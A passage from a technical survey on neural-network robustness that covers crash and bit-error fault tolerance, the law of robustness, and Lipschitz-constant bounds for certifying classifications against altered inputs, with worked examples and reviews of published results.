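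When Yu and colleagues randomly changed VGG19's weights by up to 10%, its accuracy on attacked images fell from 45% to 34%. The accuracy of ResNet56, a deeper network with skip connections, fell only from 48.5% to 45.5%. But deliberate changes of the same maximum size reduced accuracy to 8% in VGG19 and 1% in ResNet56. A network's resistance to random manufacturing variation is therefore weak evidence that it can resist an attacker who chooses the changes.

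### Skip connections and normalization

The layer-by-layer count in Fep assumes that every signal passes through every layer, but the skip connections in a residual network such as ResNet56 let signals bypass the layers inside each block. If those layers multiply an error by at most a, the whole block multiplies it by at most 1 + a, because the skip connection also passes on the original error.

With a = 0.1, ten ordinary layers would reduce an error to at most one ten-billionth of its size, while ten residual blocks can enlarge it by a factor of up to 2.6. Adding the most that each path through the blocks can contribute gives the same factor. At each block, an error can pass through the skip connection or the layers, so ten blocks offer 1,024 paths. One path avoids all the layers and carries the error at full size, ten paths cross the layers of a single block, and so on.

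The bound for a residual network therefore never falls below the size of the original error, however small a is, which fits the behaviour of the super weight in Llama-7B. Typical errors grow less than the bound allows. If the layers' contributions have random signs and do not line up with the skipped error, each block multiplies the squared error by about 1 + a². With a = 0.1, the error then grows by only about 5% over ten blocks.

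Skip connections also provide redundancy. If all neurons in one layer of an ordinary network crash, no information about the input gets past that layer, whereas a residual block whose layers crash still passes on its input. This may have helped ResNet56 withstand random weight changes, but ResNet56 differs from VGG19 in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect.

Normalization changes each layer's factor. In a trained network with batch normalization, we have to compute Fep with w × g/s in place of each weight w, where g is the neuron's learned scaling factor and s is a standard deviation recorded during training. If we made all of a neuron's incoming weights ten times larger and measured s again, s would also be ten times larger and the network would compute the same function. We therefore can't infer fragility from large stored weights before batch normalization unless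 we also know g and s.

Layer normalization, which many language models use in some form, computes the standard deviation from the current signals instead of using stored values. Before the learned scaling, the N normalized values always form a vector of Euclidean length about √N. Even a bit error that makes one signal extremely large can therefore change this vector by at most about 2√N. But the large signal also raises the standard deviation, which brings the other normalized values closer together and can erase most of the information they carried.

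### What extra width does

Widening a layer raises Fep if the weights stay the same size, but lowers it if the new neurons are copies of existing ones and the original outgoing weights are divided among them. Random initialization falls between these cases. With He initialization, the typical weight shrinks as 1/√m as the width m grows, so the width times the typical weight still grows as √m.

A crashed neuron nevertheless does less harm in a typical wide network. In a layer of m neurons, it carries about 1/m of the squared signal, so losing it changes the output by about 1/√m of its normal size, or about 10% for 100 neurons and 1% for 10,000. Later layers amplify the error no more than they amplify the signal, so the neuron's distance from the output has little effect. This estimate assumes that neurons contribute about equally, which may no longer hold after training.

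Zhu and colleagues found that average sensitivity to altered inputs first rises with width and then falls. In the first term of their bound, √m grows with the width m while e^(−m/L³) shrinks, where L is the depth. Their product peaks at m = L³/2, which is a width of 500 for 10 layers, although the omitted constants may shift the peak. They measured a rise and fall at every depth they tried. In networks with one hidden layer that started with tiny weights and changed a lot during training, sensitivity was lower and fell steadily with width. The corresponding theorem covers only the early part of training, when such a network's outputs may still be close to zero.

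An image counts as robustly classified only if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed change to the image alters the prediction. Wu and colleagues measured these two conditions separately in WideResNet-34 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes predictions that change under attack, and kept the penalty's strength constant.

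As networks got wider, they classified more ordinary images correctly, but the share of images with stable predictions fell steadily. As a result, networks at five times the basic width were slightly more robust than those at ten times. Wu and colleagues concluded that designers should use a larger penalty when training wider networks instead of reusing a value tuned on a narrow one, and their experiments supported this.

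Stability alone is a poor goal, since a network that gives every image the same label has perfectly stable predictions. Wu and colleagues found that stability declined during training as the network learned to distinguish the classes. A wider network can therefore become less stable partly because it learns more.

### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require extra parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a "law of robustness" for networks that fit noisy training data very closely. As *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the law, a network needs on the order of n × d parameters, far more than n, to fit n examples with d inputs each while keeping its Lipschitz constant moderate. More generally, the Lipschitz constant of a network with p parameters must be at least on the order of √(nd/p).

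MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. If the assumptions held exactly, a network with 470,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant on the order of 10 or more to fit the noise, even though it would have almost eight times as many parameters as there are images.

The proof compares the number of functions that a network can represent with the probability that any one of them fits the noise:

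1. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average for nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
2. The probability that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its average by a set amount at a random input is then roughly e^(−d/L²). Matching the noise at n independent inputs requires many such deviations, with a combined probability of roughly e^(−nd/L²).
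3. A network with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly e^p clearly different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the formula.

The law applies only when the labels contain noise and the network fits the training data more closely than the noise level. Dirksen and colleagues point out that robust training often fits the data only approximately, so the law might not apply to it. Real images also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the relevant d may be much smaller than 784.

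The law is a necessary condition, so it does not guarantee that a network with nd parameters will be smooth. It also does not distinguish between parameters added through width and through depth. It is therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that wider networks can have less stable predictions when the training settings stay the same.

Without isoperimetry, a weaker result holds. For any distribution of inputs within a bounded region, a network that fits the training data below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), regardless of how many parameters it has. With n = 60,000 examples and d = 784 input dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound is informative only if the effective number of dimensions is small.

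More and colleagues tried to connect this result to robust generalization, meaning whether a network that resists attacks on its training data also resists them on new data. Suppose noise contributes 0.25 to the squared error on new data, however good the network is. A network that fits the noise might have a training error of only 0.09. If an attack can change its output by at most 0.1, its error under attack on the training data is at most (√0.09 + 0.1)² = 0.16. Its error on new data is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.09. A smooth network that fits the noise will therefore seem more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

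Such a gap is possible only if the set of available functions is flexible enough to fit random noise. More and colleagues measure this flexibility with Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best function in the set matches random signs. This complexity depends on the Lipschitz constant, so the gap implies a lower bound on the constant, again of order n^(1/d).

They then considered only functions with a small error under attack. The lower bound for these functions weakens as the attack size (the largest allowed input change) grows. They interpret this dependence as a change in the law at a finer scale, but it seems to come from the proof. A function with a small error under attack also has a small error without one, so their theorem still applies with the attack size set to zero. This gives a stronger lower bound for the same functions, again of order n^(1/d) and independent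 of the attack.

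## Tests of the estimates against failed neurons and weights

An estimate of the output error is unsafe if it is lower than the real error, but if it is far higher, a designer may reject a network that would have tolerated the failures. To test the estimates, researchers have to switch off neurons in actual networks and measure the error.

### Erf and the measured error on handwritten digits

In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues compared Erf_av with Ω in small ReLU networks trained on the MNIST digits. Some networks had three layers of 8 neurons and others had a single layer of 48. Each had ten outputs, giving the probability of each digit. They trained the 48-neuron networks with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Accuracy across all the networks ranged from 65% to 97%. The two months of runs mentioned earlier covered every combination of up to five crashes among the 48 neurons.

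Erf_av overestimated the measured error at every dropout rate. Networks trained with more dropout had smaller errors after crashes, but Erf_av overestimated those errors by more, so it was closest for the network trained without dropout.

El Mhamdi and colleagues used the estimate to choose between networks. With an error limit of 0.15, they concluded that the three networks with dropout could tolerate three crashed neurons but the one without dropout could not. With a limit of 0.03, only the networks with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.3 could lose a neuron. These limits apply to the output probabilities, so an error within them need not change the classification. For example, if the probability of a digit falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the network still classifies the image as that digit.

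With a single layer, the average error was certain not to exceed the estimate, because Erf_av is then f × C_1 × w_av and the gap in the proof affects only deeper networks. But the comparison across dropout rates used a stricter measure that the theorem does not cover, the error after the most damaging set of crashes for each image, averaged over the images. This error can exceed Erf_av. In the earlier layer with one weight of 0.91 and nine of 0.01, Erf_av is 0.1 but the worst crash changes the output by 0.91. Erf_av probably stayed above the error in the trained networks because C_1 is the largest output of any neuron on any input, and most neurons output much less on most images.

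Tests on a single layer also leave most of the formula unchecked, because K and the weights between layers matter only when an error has to cross another layer. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not report a separate comparison for the three-layer networks. Their experiments on four-layer random networks examined how the error grows with K and the weights, not how close Erf comes to the error.

### What a safe estimate can decide

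An upper bound can show that a network meets a requirement, but not that it fails one. If the limit is 0.15 and Erf_av is 0.10, the average error is acceptable. If Erf_av is 0.20, the real error could be 0.19 or 0.05. Rejecting the network without dropout was reasonable because its estimate was close to the measured error. The same reasoning could lead someone to wrongly reject a network trained with dropout, for which the estimate was much too high.

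The estimate probably also becomes less accurate as more neurons crash, so one that is close for five crashes may be of little use for 50. Suppose every neuron outputs 1 and the outgoing weights all have the same size w but random signs. After five crashes, the bound is 5w and the average error is about 1.9w, so the bound is 2.7 times too high. After 50 crashes, as in the satellite example, it is about nine times too high because more of the errors cancel.

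Averaging over inputs can also hide rare but large errors. In the random ReLU networks, the largest error on any input was typically about 100 times the average of each input's worst error. In the sigmoid networks, the two were similar. Even an accurate average is therefore not enough for someone who needs a guarantee for every input to a ReLU network.

### Estimating the effect of each neuron

In *Fatal Brain Damage*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin (2019) replaced the products of weights with each neuron's actual effect on the output. The paper was later revised and retitled *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. It assumes each neuron in a layer crashes independently with a small probability p, and it treats crashed neurons as missing inputs to the following layers.

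An exact calculation for N neurons has to consider 2^N combinations of working and crashed neurons, and the NP-hardness proof described earlier makes a general shortcut unlikely. When crashes are rare, however, almost all the error comes from cases in which only one neuron fails. If d_i is the change in the output when neuron i crashes alone, then approximately

mean error = p × Σ d_i and variance = p × Σ d_i².

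This takes one run per neuron, plus one for the intact network. In a wide layer, each neuron carries only a small part of the signal, so we can approximate d_i by −g_i × x_i, where x_i is the neuron's signal and g_i is the slope of the output with respect to that signal. One backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives all the slopes.

We can try both methods on the small ReLU network from the beginning by treating its two inputs as neurons that may crash. On the input (1, 0.5), the network returns 4. It returns 0.5 if the first input is missing and 6.5 if the second is missing. The table assumes that each input fails with 1% probability.

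| Method | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all combinations | −0.0103 | 0.43 |
| One crash at a time | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| Slope times signal | −0.04 | 0.70 |

The calculation with one crash at a time is almost exact. The slope method is less accurate because it assumes that neuron A keeps responding as the first input shrinks from 1 to 0, but A stops responding halfway, when its sum reaches zero. In a wide layer, a single crash shifts each later sum only slightly, so it is less likely to stop a later neuron from responding.

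The spectral bound multiplies the spectral norms of the layers by the length of the lost signal. When the first input is missing, the bound is about 9.1, while the true change is 3.5. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider such bounds pessimistic. These bounds treat every layer as stretching the error as much as it can, and they don't account for which neurons are active on a given input. The slopes include both how much each layer stretches the error and which neurons are active.

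The same slopes determine how a network responds to small changes in its input, which El Mhamdi and colleagues see as a reason to study crashes and adversarial examples together. The two effects can still differ greatly for a single neuron, because a crash has no effect if the neuron's signal is already zero, however steeply the output depends on that signal.

### Ranking networks by crash tolerance

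El Mhamdi and colleagues tested whether the estimates could rank networks correctly, because even a bound that is ten times too high for every network would still put them in the right order. They measured the share of network pairs that each estimate put in the wrong order, which would be 50% for random guessing.

The first experiments measured the error caused by switching off random sets of neurons in sigmoid networks of about 50 neurons, trained to predict house prices in Boston. Only the two methods based on individual neurons gave meaningful rankings, and testing one crash at a time always worked better than using slopes. The spectral bound and the sharper bound that multiplies matrices of absolute weights both failed. Random ReLU networks of about 20 neurons gave similar results.

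This test favoured the successful methods. With 50 neurons and a crash probability of 0.001, about 95% of the time no neuron crashes. When there is a crash, it involves a single neuron in about 98% of cases. These single-neuron crashes are the cases that the first method calculates, so it was almost certain to succeed. The poor results of the weight-based bounds are more informative, because the test did not particularly disadvantage them.

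In a harder test, El Mhamdi and colleagues trained sigmoid networks of about 100 neurons on MNIST with ten dropout rates from 0 to 0.06, repeating the experiment ten times. Each neuron then crashed with probability 0.05, so about five failed at once. This time, the correct ranking of the networks was the order of their training dropout rates.

| Quantity used for ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
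|---|---|
| Variance from the neurons' effects | 3.6% |
| Two spectral estimates | 24.8% and 31.7% |
| Mean error from the neurons' effects | 40.8% |

The weight norms did not rank the networks correctly either. This is evidence against the idea that low weights indicate robustness, at least for networks that differ only in dropout rate.

The dropout rate seems a fairly good stand-in for crash tolerance here because, of the quantities the researchers examined, dropout most affected the average error after crashes. But they used a cut-off of 0.03 for the dropout rate because they saw no change beyond it. The 3.6% figure therefore shows that the variance can detect the effect of a little dropout in otherwise similar networks. A designer choosing between networks with different widths or activation functions would need a different test.

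El Mhamdi and colleagues also used the estimated variance as a penalty during training, in place of dropout. These networks tolerated crashes about as well as those trained with dropout. This supports the estimate more strongly than a ranking does, because lowering the estimated variance also improved measured performance after crashes.

The 2019 work also includes something close to a ranking test of Erf. In the supplement, El Mhamdi and colleagues show that their restated version of Erf, which uses the largest mean weight into any neuron, depends on the weights in the same way as a product of layer norms. They left a related variance formula out of the main paper because the norm bound had not produced good experimental results. This counts against using Erf to compare networks, but does not directly test the 2017 formula.

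### Why dropout affects the variance

Training plausibly explains the failure of the mean error. It ends when small changes to the weights no longer affect the average loss, the error measure that it minimizes. If every neuron in a layer crashes with a small probability p, the layer's average signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − p. To a first approximation, this has the same effect on the average output as shrinking all the layer's outgoing weights by that factor. Rare crashes should therefore leave the average loss almost unchanged.

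El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this for smooth activation functions and offer it as a reason why trained networks tolerate faults. In sigmoid networks trained on the Boston data, the predicted change in the loss did shrink as training progressed. But it would shrink in any fully trained network, robust or fragile, so the mean error may be of little use for ranking networks by robustness. Large positive and negative changes can also cancel in the average.

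The variance does not have this problem. Suppose the intact network returns y, the correct value is t, and crashes add an error Δ. The expected squared error is then

(y − t)² + 2(y − t) × mean(Δ) + mean(Δ²).

Training with dropout minimizes the whole expression, but El Mhamdi and colleagues keep only the first two terms in their analysis. The last term equals the variance plus the square of the mean, and grows with the squared effect of every neuron. Dropout therefore discourages the network from relying heavily on any one neuron, even if the errors would cancel on average. This fits the greater crash tolerance of dropout networks in 2017 and the success of the variance in the ranking test.

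### Wider and larger networks

The earlier result that the variance falls as 1/n in a layer of n neurons assumes that neighbouring neurons compute similar functions, which is not true of networks with random initial weights. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that in a simple weighted sum with random weights, the variance of the crash error is p times the variance of the output, whatever the width. With p = 1%, the typical error is 10% of the typical output for both 100 and 10,000 neurons, so extra neurons help only if the network uses them redundantly.

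Ordinary training may not produce enough redundancy. El Mhamdi and colleagues trained sigmoid networks on MNIST with between 50 and a few thousand neurons in the first layer. The effect of each neuron shrank with width, but more slowly than the theory requires. When they added a penalty that made neighbouring neurons similar, the effects shrank at the expected rate, but accuracy fell from 98% to 90%. Results were similar on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. Networks trained on the Boston data met the condition without the penalty.

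The proof also becomes weaker for very wide layers. The variance is of order p/n, and the error in this approximation is of order (p + 1/n)³. For p = 1%, the two are about equal at 10,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors. For wider layers, the proof does not guarantee that the variance keeps falling. El Mhamdi and colleagues tried and failed to prove a better limit.

The mean and variance of the error also give a guarantee. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the error exceeds its mean by at least t is at most the variance divided by t². If the variance is 0.0001 and t is 0.1, the probability is at most 1%. In one run of the procedure for building networks with such a guarantee, the first network met the requirement in testing, but the theorem did not yet apply to it, so the procedure had to make the network smoother and then wider.

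To reduce the risk further, they propose running several independent copies of the network and taking the median output. They state that if each copy fails with a probability below 1/3, the median of R copies fails with a probability below (1/3)^(R/2), which is about one in a million for 25 copies. But the formula leaves out the number of ways half the copies can fail. If each copy fails almost a third of the time, the true probability for 25 copies is about 4%. Adding copies still reduces the risk exponentially, but a designer needs far more of them than the formula implies.

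For larger networks, El Mhamdi and colleagues compared three image classifiers with a crash probability of 1% in every layer. To a first approximation, the variances from different layers add up. In their earlier test on a random four-layer network, the sum was off by a few percent. The standard deviations below follow from the logarithms of the variance that they reported, assuming these are natural logarithms, which is consistent with the known sizes of the networks.

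| Network | Layers | Parameters | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 23 | about 140 million | 0.00009 |
| VGG19 | 26 | about 140 million | 0.0001 |
| MobileNet | 93 | about 4 million | 0.011 |

The layer counts include steps without weights. MobileNet's error is about 120 times as large as VGG16's, which fits the theory's prediction that narrow layers and more layers increase the variance. MobileNet differs from the VGG networks in both width and number of layers, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also gives only one variance per network, so it doesn't show whether the estimates match measurements.

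### Faults in accelerator hardware

These tests assume that individual neurons fail, as they would on a neuromorphic chip, but most networks run on other hardware. An accelerator, a chip designed to speed up neural networks, usually has far fewer arithmetic units than the network has neurons. Each unit does the calculations for many neurons in turn, so one faulty unit can corrupt many signals. To apply Fep, a designer would have to count every affected neuron as failed and know how far each signal could deviate.

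Engineers have mostly studied such faults by causing them on purpose, a method called fault injection. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and colleagues that tested how bit errors from hardware failures spread through a network. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) describes simulator experiments on how resilience depends on the data type, the values, the reuse of data and the type of layer. In Fep, the data type and the values would affect C, the largest error that a failed neuron sends, and data reuse would affect the number of failures, neither of which can be calculated from the weights alone.

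*Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) uses a normal distribution to model the combined effect of soft errors, which are temporary bit errors that don't damage the circuit. It uses this distribution because the errors spread across many neurons and accumulate. The paper reports that experiments confirmed its models, and it uses them to examine how the parameters of convolutional networks affect resilience.

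This approach accounts for errors cancelling each other, which Fep does not. If 10,000 independent errors of size 0.001 reach the output with random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, while the worst case is 10. But a normal distribution is a good model of the sum only if no single error dominates. An exponent error that turns a small weight into 10^37 violates this condition.

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline* (2025) simulates an accelerator that uses 8-bit numbers and injects faults into its flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. Testing a real chip in a particle beam would reproduce actual conditions more accurately, but researchers can observe only a few of its signals. In the simulation, they can follow a fault from one part of the circuit to the next. The experiments by Huang, Di and Li on language models, described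 earlier, also located sensitive components by injecting errors.

These hardware studies are about bit errors, whereas Erf was designed for crashed neurons, so they do not show how accurate Erf is. The 2017 comparison on 48 neurons is the most direct test its developers have reported. Those networks had only one layer, so the comparison did not test how well Fep and Erf predict the spread of an error from layer to layer.

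## The Lipschitz constant of the whole network and altered inputs

An altered input introduces an error at the start of a network, so the error can pass through every layer, whereas an error from a failed neuron begins partway through. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network limits how large the error from an altered input can become at the output.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for small changes to an image that most increased a network's error, and found some that people could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights. To find out how unstable a network could be, they bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiplied the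 bounds, and they applied this method to the layers of AlexNet.

### The product bound

Suppose a network receives two different inputs. The first layer's weights stretch the difference between them by at most the spectral norm of the weight matrix, written ‖W_1‖. The biases have no effect because they are the same for both inputs. The activation function then multiplies the difference by at most K, and the next layer repeats both steps. For a network with L layers and a final set of weights into the output, this gives

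Lipschitz constant ≤ K^L × ‖W_1‖ × ‖W_2‖ × … × ‖W_(L+1)‖.

This product bound depends on all three properties that El Mhamdi and colleagues identified. Each layer contributes a factor of K times the spectral norm of its weights, and the depth sets the number of factors. As with Fep, extra layers increase the bound only if their factors are typically above 1.

Fep uses the width times the largest weight where the product bound uses the spectral norm. If ten neurons each have ten incoming weights of 0.1, both quantities are 1. If the weights from one sending neuron are instead 0.91 and all the others are 0.01, the width times the largest weight rises to 9.1, but the spectral norm rises only to 2.9. A few large weights therefore raise the product bound less than Fep.

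A convolutional layer also computes weighted sums, so it has a spectral norm, although its full matrix can be enormous. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed such norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most.

The product bound fails for standard attention layers, which combine information from different words or image patches in a transformer. Attention multiplies its inputs by weights that depend on those inputs, so its slope can grow without limit as the inputs grow, like the slope of x². A finite bound for a transformer requires limiting the size of the inputs to each attention layer.

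### From the constant to a certificate

Suppose a classifier gives class A a higher score than class B, and let M be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. If an input moves by a distance d, the difference shrinks by at most M × d, so it stays positive as long as d is smaller than the original difference divided by M. If the original difference is 2 and M = 4, no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can reverse the order of the two classes.

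With more than two classes, we have to repeat the calculation for every other class and take the smallest result, which may not come from the class with the second-highest score. If a third class scores 3 below the top class but the difference between their scores has M = 10, the certified distance falls to 0.3.

If we know only the constant L of the whole vector of scores, we can use the bound M ≤ √2 × L. The factor √2 covers the case where one score falls while the other rises by the same amount. With L = 4 and a margin of 2, the certified distance is about 0.35.

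The distance also depends on the norm. A certified Euclidean distance of 0.5 covers a change of almost 0.5 to one pixel of an MNIST image. But if all 784 pixels change by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change is 28 times that amount, so the certificate covers only changes below about 0.018 per pixel.

Now suppose we multiply the weights and biases of the last layer by 10. The margin rises from 2 to 20 and M from 4 to 40, so the certified distance is still 0.5, and the same altered images fool the network. We therefore cannot judge a classification's robustness from the Lipschitz constant alone.

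Szegedy and colleagues correctly point out that a large upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant does not prove that adversarial examples exist. They add that a small bound rules them out, but this is true only if the bound is small relative to the margin.

*Explaining Adversarial Examples by Local Properties of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that in most cases the networks reduced the distance between an adversarial example and the original image, which corresponds to a local constant below 1, but still misclassified the example. Even a network that shrinks every difference between inputs can be fragile if its margins are smaller than the differences that remain.

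A certificate remains valid if we replace M with an upper bound, though the certified distance shrinks. In the small ReLU network from the beginning, the true constant gives a distance of about 0.12 at the input (1, 0.5), which equals the distance to the nearest misclassified input. The product bound gives 0.11. A lower bound on M would increase the certified distance, and the classification might already have changed at that distance.

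### Why the product bound is loose

The product bound is too high when successive layers stretch different directions, as random layers usually do. Suppose W_1 = diag(1, 0.1) and W_2 = diag(0.1, 1), so the first layer divides a signal's second component by 10 and the second layer divides its first component by 10. Both spectral norms are 1, so the product bound is 1. But the two layers together shrink each component to a tenth of its size, and a ReLU between them cannot enlarge it, so the true constant is at most 0.1.

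The product bound's overestimate can compound with depth. If we repeat this pair of layers ten times, the bound is still 1, while the true constant is at most one ten-billionth. Real layers are rarely so badly matched, but even an overestimate of a factor of 2 per layer grows to a factor of about 10^15 over 50 layers.

Syed and Hu (2025) identify another cause in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. The product bound holds for every activation function whose slope stays between −1 and 1, but the slope of ReLU is never negative. This makes a difference in a network with one input x, where neuron A computes ReLU(x), neuron B computes ReLU(x − 3), and the output is A minus B. Both layers' weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

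With ReLU, the true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the output rises at the same rate as x between 0 and 3 and is flat elsewhere. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value, A rises and B falls between 0 and 3, so the output rises twice as fast as x and the product bound is exact. A tighter bound for the ReLU network has to use the fact that ReLU's slope cannot be negative.

### Measured gaps

Nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly, but we can bound it from above and below. The constant equals the network's steepest slope over all inputs, so the steepest slope among a sample of inputs is a lower bound. Khromov and Singh computed this lower bound on training data and compared it with the product bound, which is an upper bound.

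In a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, the lower bound was 135.8 and the product bound was 389.1. The problem was small enough to sample a million points across the whole input range, and the steepest slope found was 144.2. If that is close to the true constant, the product bound was about 2.7 times the true value and the lower bound was only about 6% below it. The output changed fastest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points were close to these boundaries.

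For ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. It was already about 10^27 before training. If the true constant is near the lower bound, a certificate based on the product bound covers a distance about 10^40 times smaller than the true constant would allow, far below the smallest change an image file can represent.

Several checks suggest that the true constant near realistic images is close to the lower bound. For the related network ResNet18, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and averaged them in pairs. The slopes at the resulting images were less than twice as steep. In small convolutional networks, adversarially altered images raised the lower bound by only a few percent, and sometimes lowered it. But these images were altered to maximize the classification error rather than the slope, and no sample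 can rule out a narrow, steep region elsewhere. Although the checks are good evidence about typical data, they are therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

Both bounds grew during training. In a network with one layer of 256 neurons, the lower bound rose 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. In a network with 65,536 neurons, the lower bound rose 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold. So the ratio of the product bound to the lower bound hardly changed in the narrower network and fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wider one, although Khromov and Singh describe the bounds as drifting apart. In ResNet50, the ratio clearly grew. The paper's fitted curves imply that between the 60th and the 90th pass through the data, the product bound rose about 19-fold and the lower bound by about 22%.

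Part of this growth may be harmless. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the scores grow, so training tends to enlarge the margins along with the constant. The constants also grew when Khromov and Singh trained with squared error, so cross-entropy is not the only cause. We would have to divide the margins by the constants to learn whether training made the classifications less robust.

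Width had a less regular effect. The table shows the lower bound for convolutional networks of increasing width, each trained once on CIFAR-10.

| Channels in the first layer | Steepest slope at a training image |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

On CIFAR-100, Khromov and Singh found that both bounds on the Lipschitz constant peaked at about the width at which a network has just enough parameters to fit its training data, as did the error on new data. A network with barely enough parameters can fit the data in only a few ways, while a wider one can fit them more smoothly. This agrees with the law of robustness, although the law does not predict where the peak lies.

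However, in fully connected networks trained on a small dataset, the product bound began to rise again at large widths. The choice of bound can therefore change the conclusion about whether extra width helps. These networks had ordinary training, so the results do not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that wider networks make less stable predictions under adversarial training.

Khromov and Singh also trained networks with one to five layers of 64 neurons. According to their fitted curves, going from two layers to five multiplied the product bound by about 21 and the lower bound by about 6, though five depths are too few to establish the exact rate of growth. Before training, the same increase in depth divided the lower bound by about 10. The effect of depth measured in randomly initialized networks can therefore reverse after training.

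### Tighter upper bounds

A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so each pattern of active neurons has its own matrix. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of these matrices, counting only patterns that some input can produce. Fifty neurons have about 10^15 possible patterns. Khromov and Singh cite a proof from 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. A greedy search through the patterns is faster, but it may miss the one with the largest norm and return a value below the true constant, which can't be used to certify robustness.

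Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed LipSDP, which avoids the search by using limits on each neuron's slope. We can carry out the idea by hand for the network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 3). If x changes by Δ, let a and b be the changes in the outputs of A and B. Since the slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, a lies between 0 and Δ, so a(Δ − a) cannot be negative. The same holds for b(Δ − b). Expanding the brackets confirms that

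Δ² − (a − b)² = 2a(Δ − a) + 2b(Δ − b) + (Δ − a − b)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change a − b is never larger than Δ. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and this bound is exact.

The proof depends on choosing the right multiplier for each neuron, which here is 2 for both. LipSDP searches for the multipliers that give the lowest bound. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can reliably solve at moderate sizes. The method also works for activation functions with other ranges of slopes, such as the sigmoid, whose slope lies between 0 and 1/4.

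Using one multiplier per layer is fastest, and using one per neuron is more accurate. Fazlyab and colleagues also offer a version with a multiplier for every pair of neurons, which they describe as the most accurate. But this version relies on the false lemma that the slope limits also apply to the difference between two neurons.

The same small network is a counterexample. Neurons A and B always receive the same change Δ, so the difference between the changes in their sums is 0. According to the lemma, their outputs must then change equally, and we can make the bound for the network as close to 0 as we like. Yet the output rises as fast as the input between 0 and 3. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the version with all pairs gave bounds that almost coincided with a lower bound, but this agreement is not evidence of accuracy if the method can return values that are too low. The version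 with one multiplier per neuron does not use the lemma and is valid.

Even this version requires too much computation for large networks. Its matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so 10,000 neurons require a matrix with 100 million entries, and the solver has to process this matrix repeatedly.

ECLipsE-Fast, which Syed and Hu describe as the previous state of the art among fast methods, uses a fixed formula for the multipliers and needs no solver. It passes through the network once, computing about one matrix norm per layer. At each layer, it updates a matrix that records how far a difference can have grown in each direction. The product bound keeps only one number per layer, so it loses this directional information.

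Syed and Hu derive further formulas of this kind. ECLipsE-SN scales the multiplier from ECLipsE-Fast by a constant c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, based on a sum of absolute values instead of a spectral norm. The table shows the methods' results on the two examples above.

| Method | Layers that stretch different directions | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 3) |
|---|---|---|
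| Product bound | 1 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| ECLipsE-SN with c = 1.9 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| ECLipsE-GC with c = 1 | 0.1 | 1.41 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 0.1 | 1 |
| True constant | 0.1 | 1 |

ECLipsE-GC is exact in the first example but no better than ECLipsE-Fast in the second, where ECLipsE-SN comes close to the true constant. Syed and Hu also find that no formula is best for every network. Since every result is a valid upper bound, a designer can compute several and keep the lowest. Syed and Hu report that this consistently improves on ECLipsE-Fast. The lowest bound cannot improve on LipSDP's, because LipSDP's search includes the multipliers that each formula gives. The best value of c is also hard to find in a deep network, since the best choice for one layer depends on the weights of later layers.

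### Global and local constants

Even the exact global constant can be a poor guide to robustness at a particular input, because the steepest part of the network may be far from that input. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a certificate that uses only the local constant. Let M_R be the Lipschitz constant of the score difference within a distance R of the input. A change to the input cannot alter the classification if it is smaller than both R and the margin divided by M_R. The limit R is necessary because M_R does not bound how fast the score difference changes farther away.

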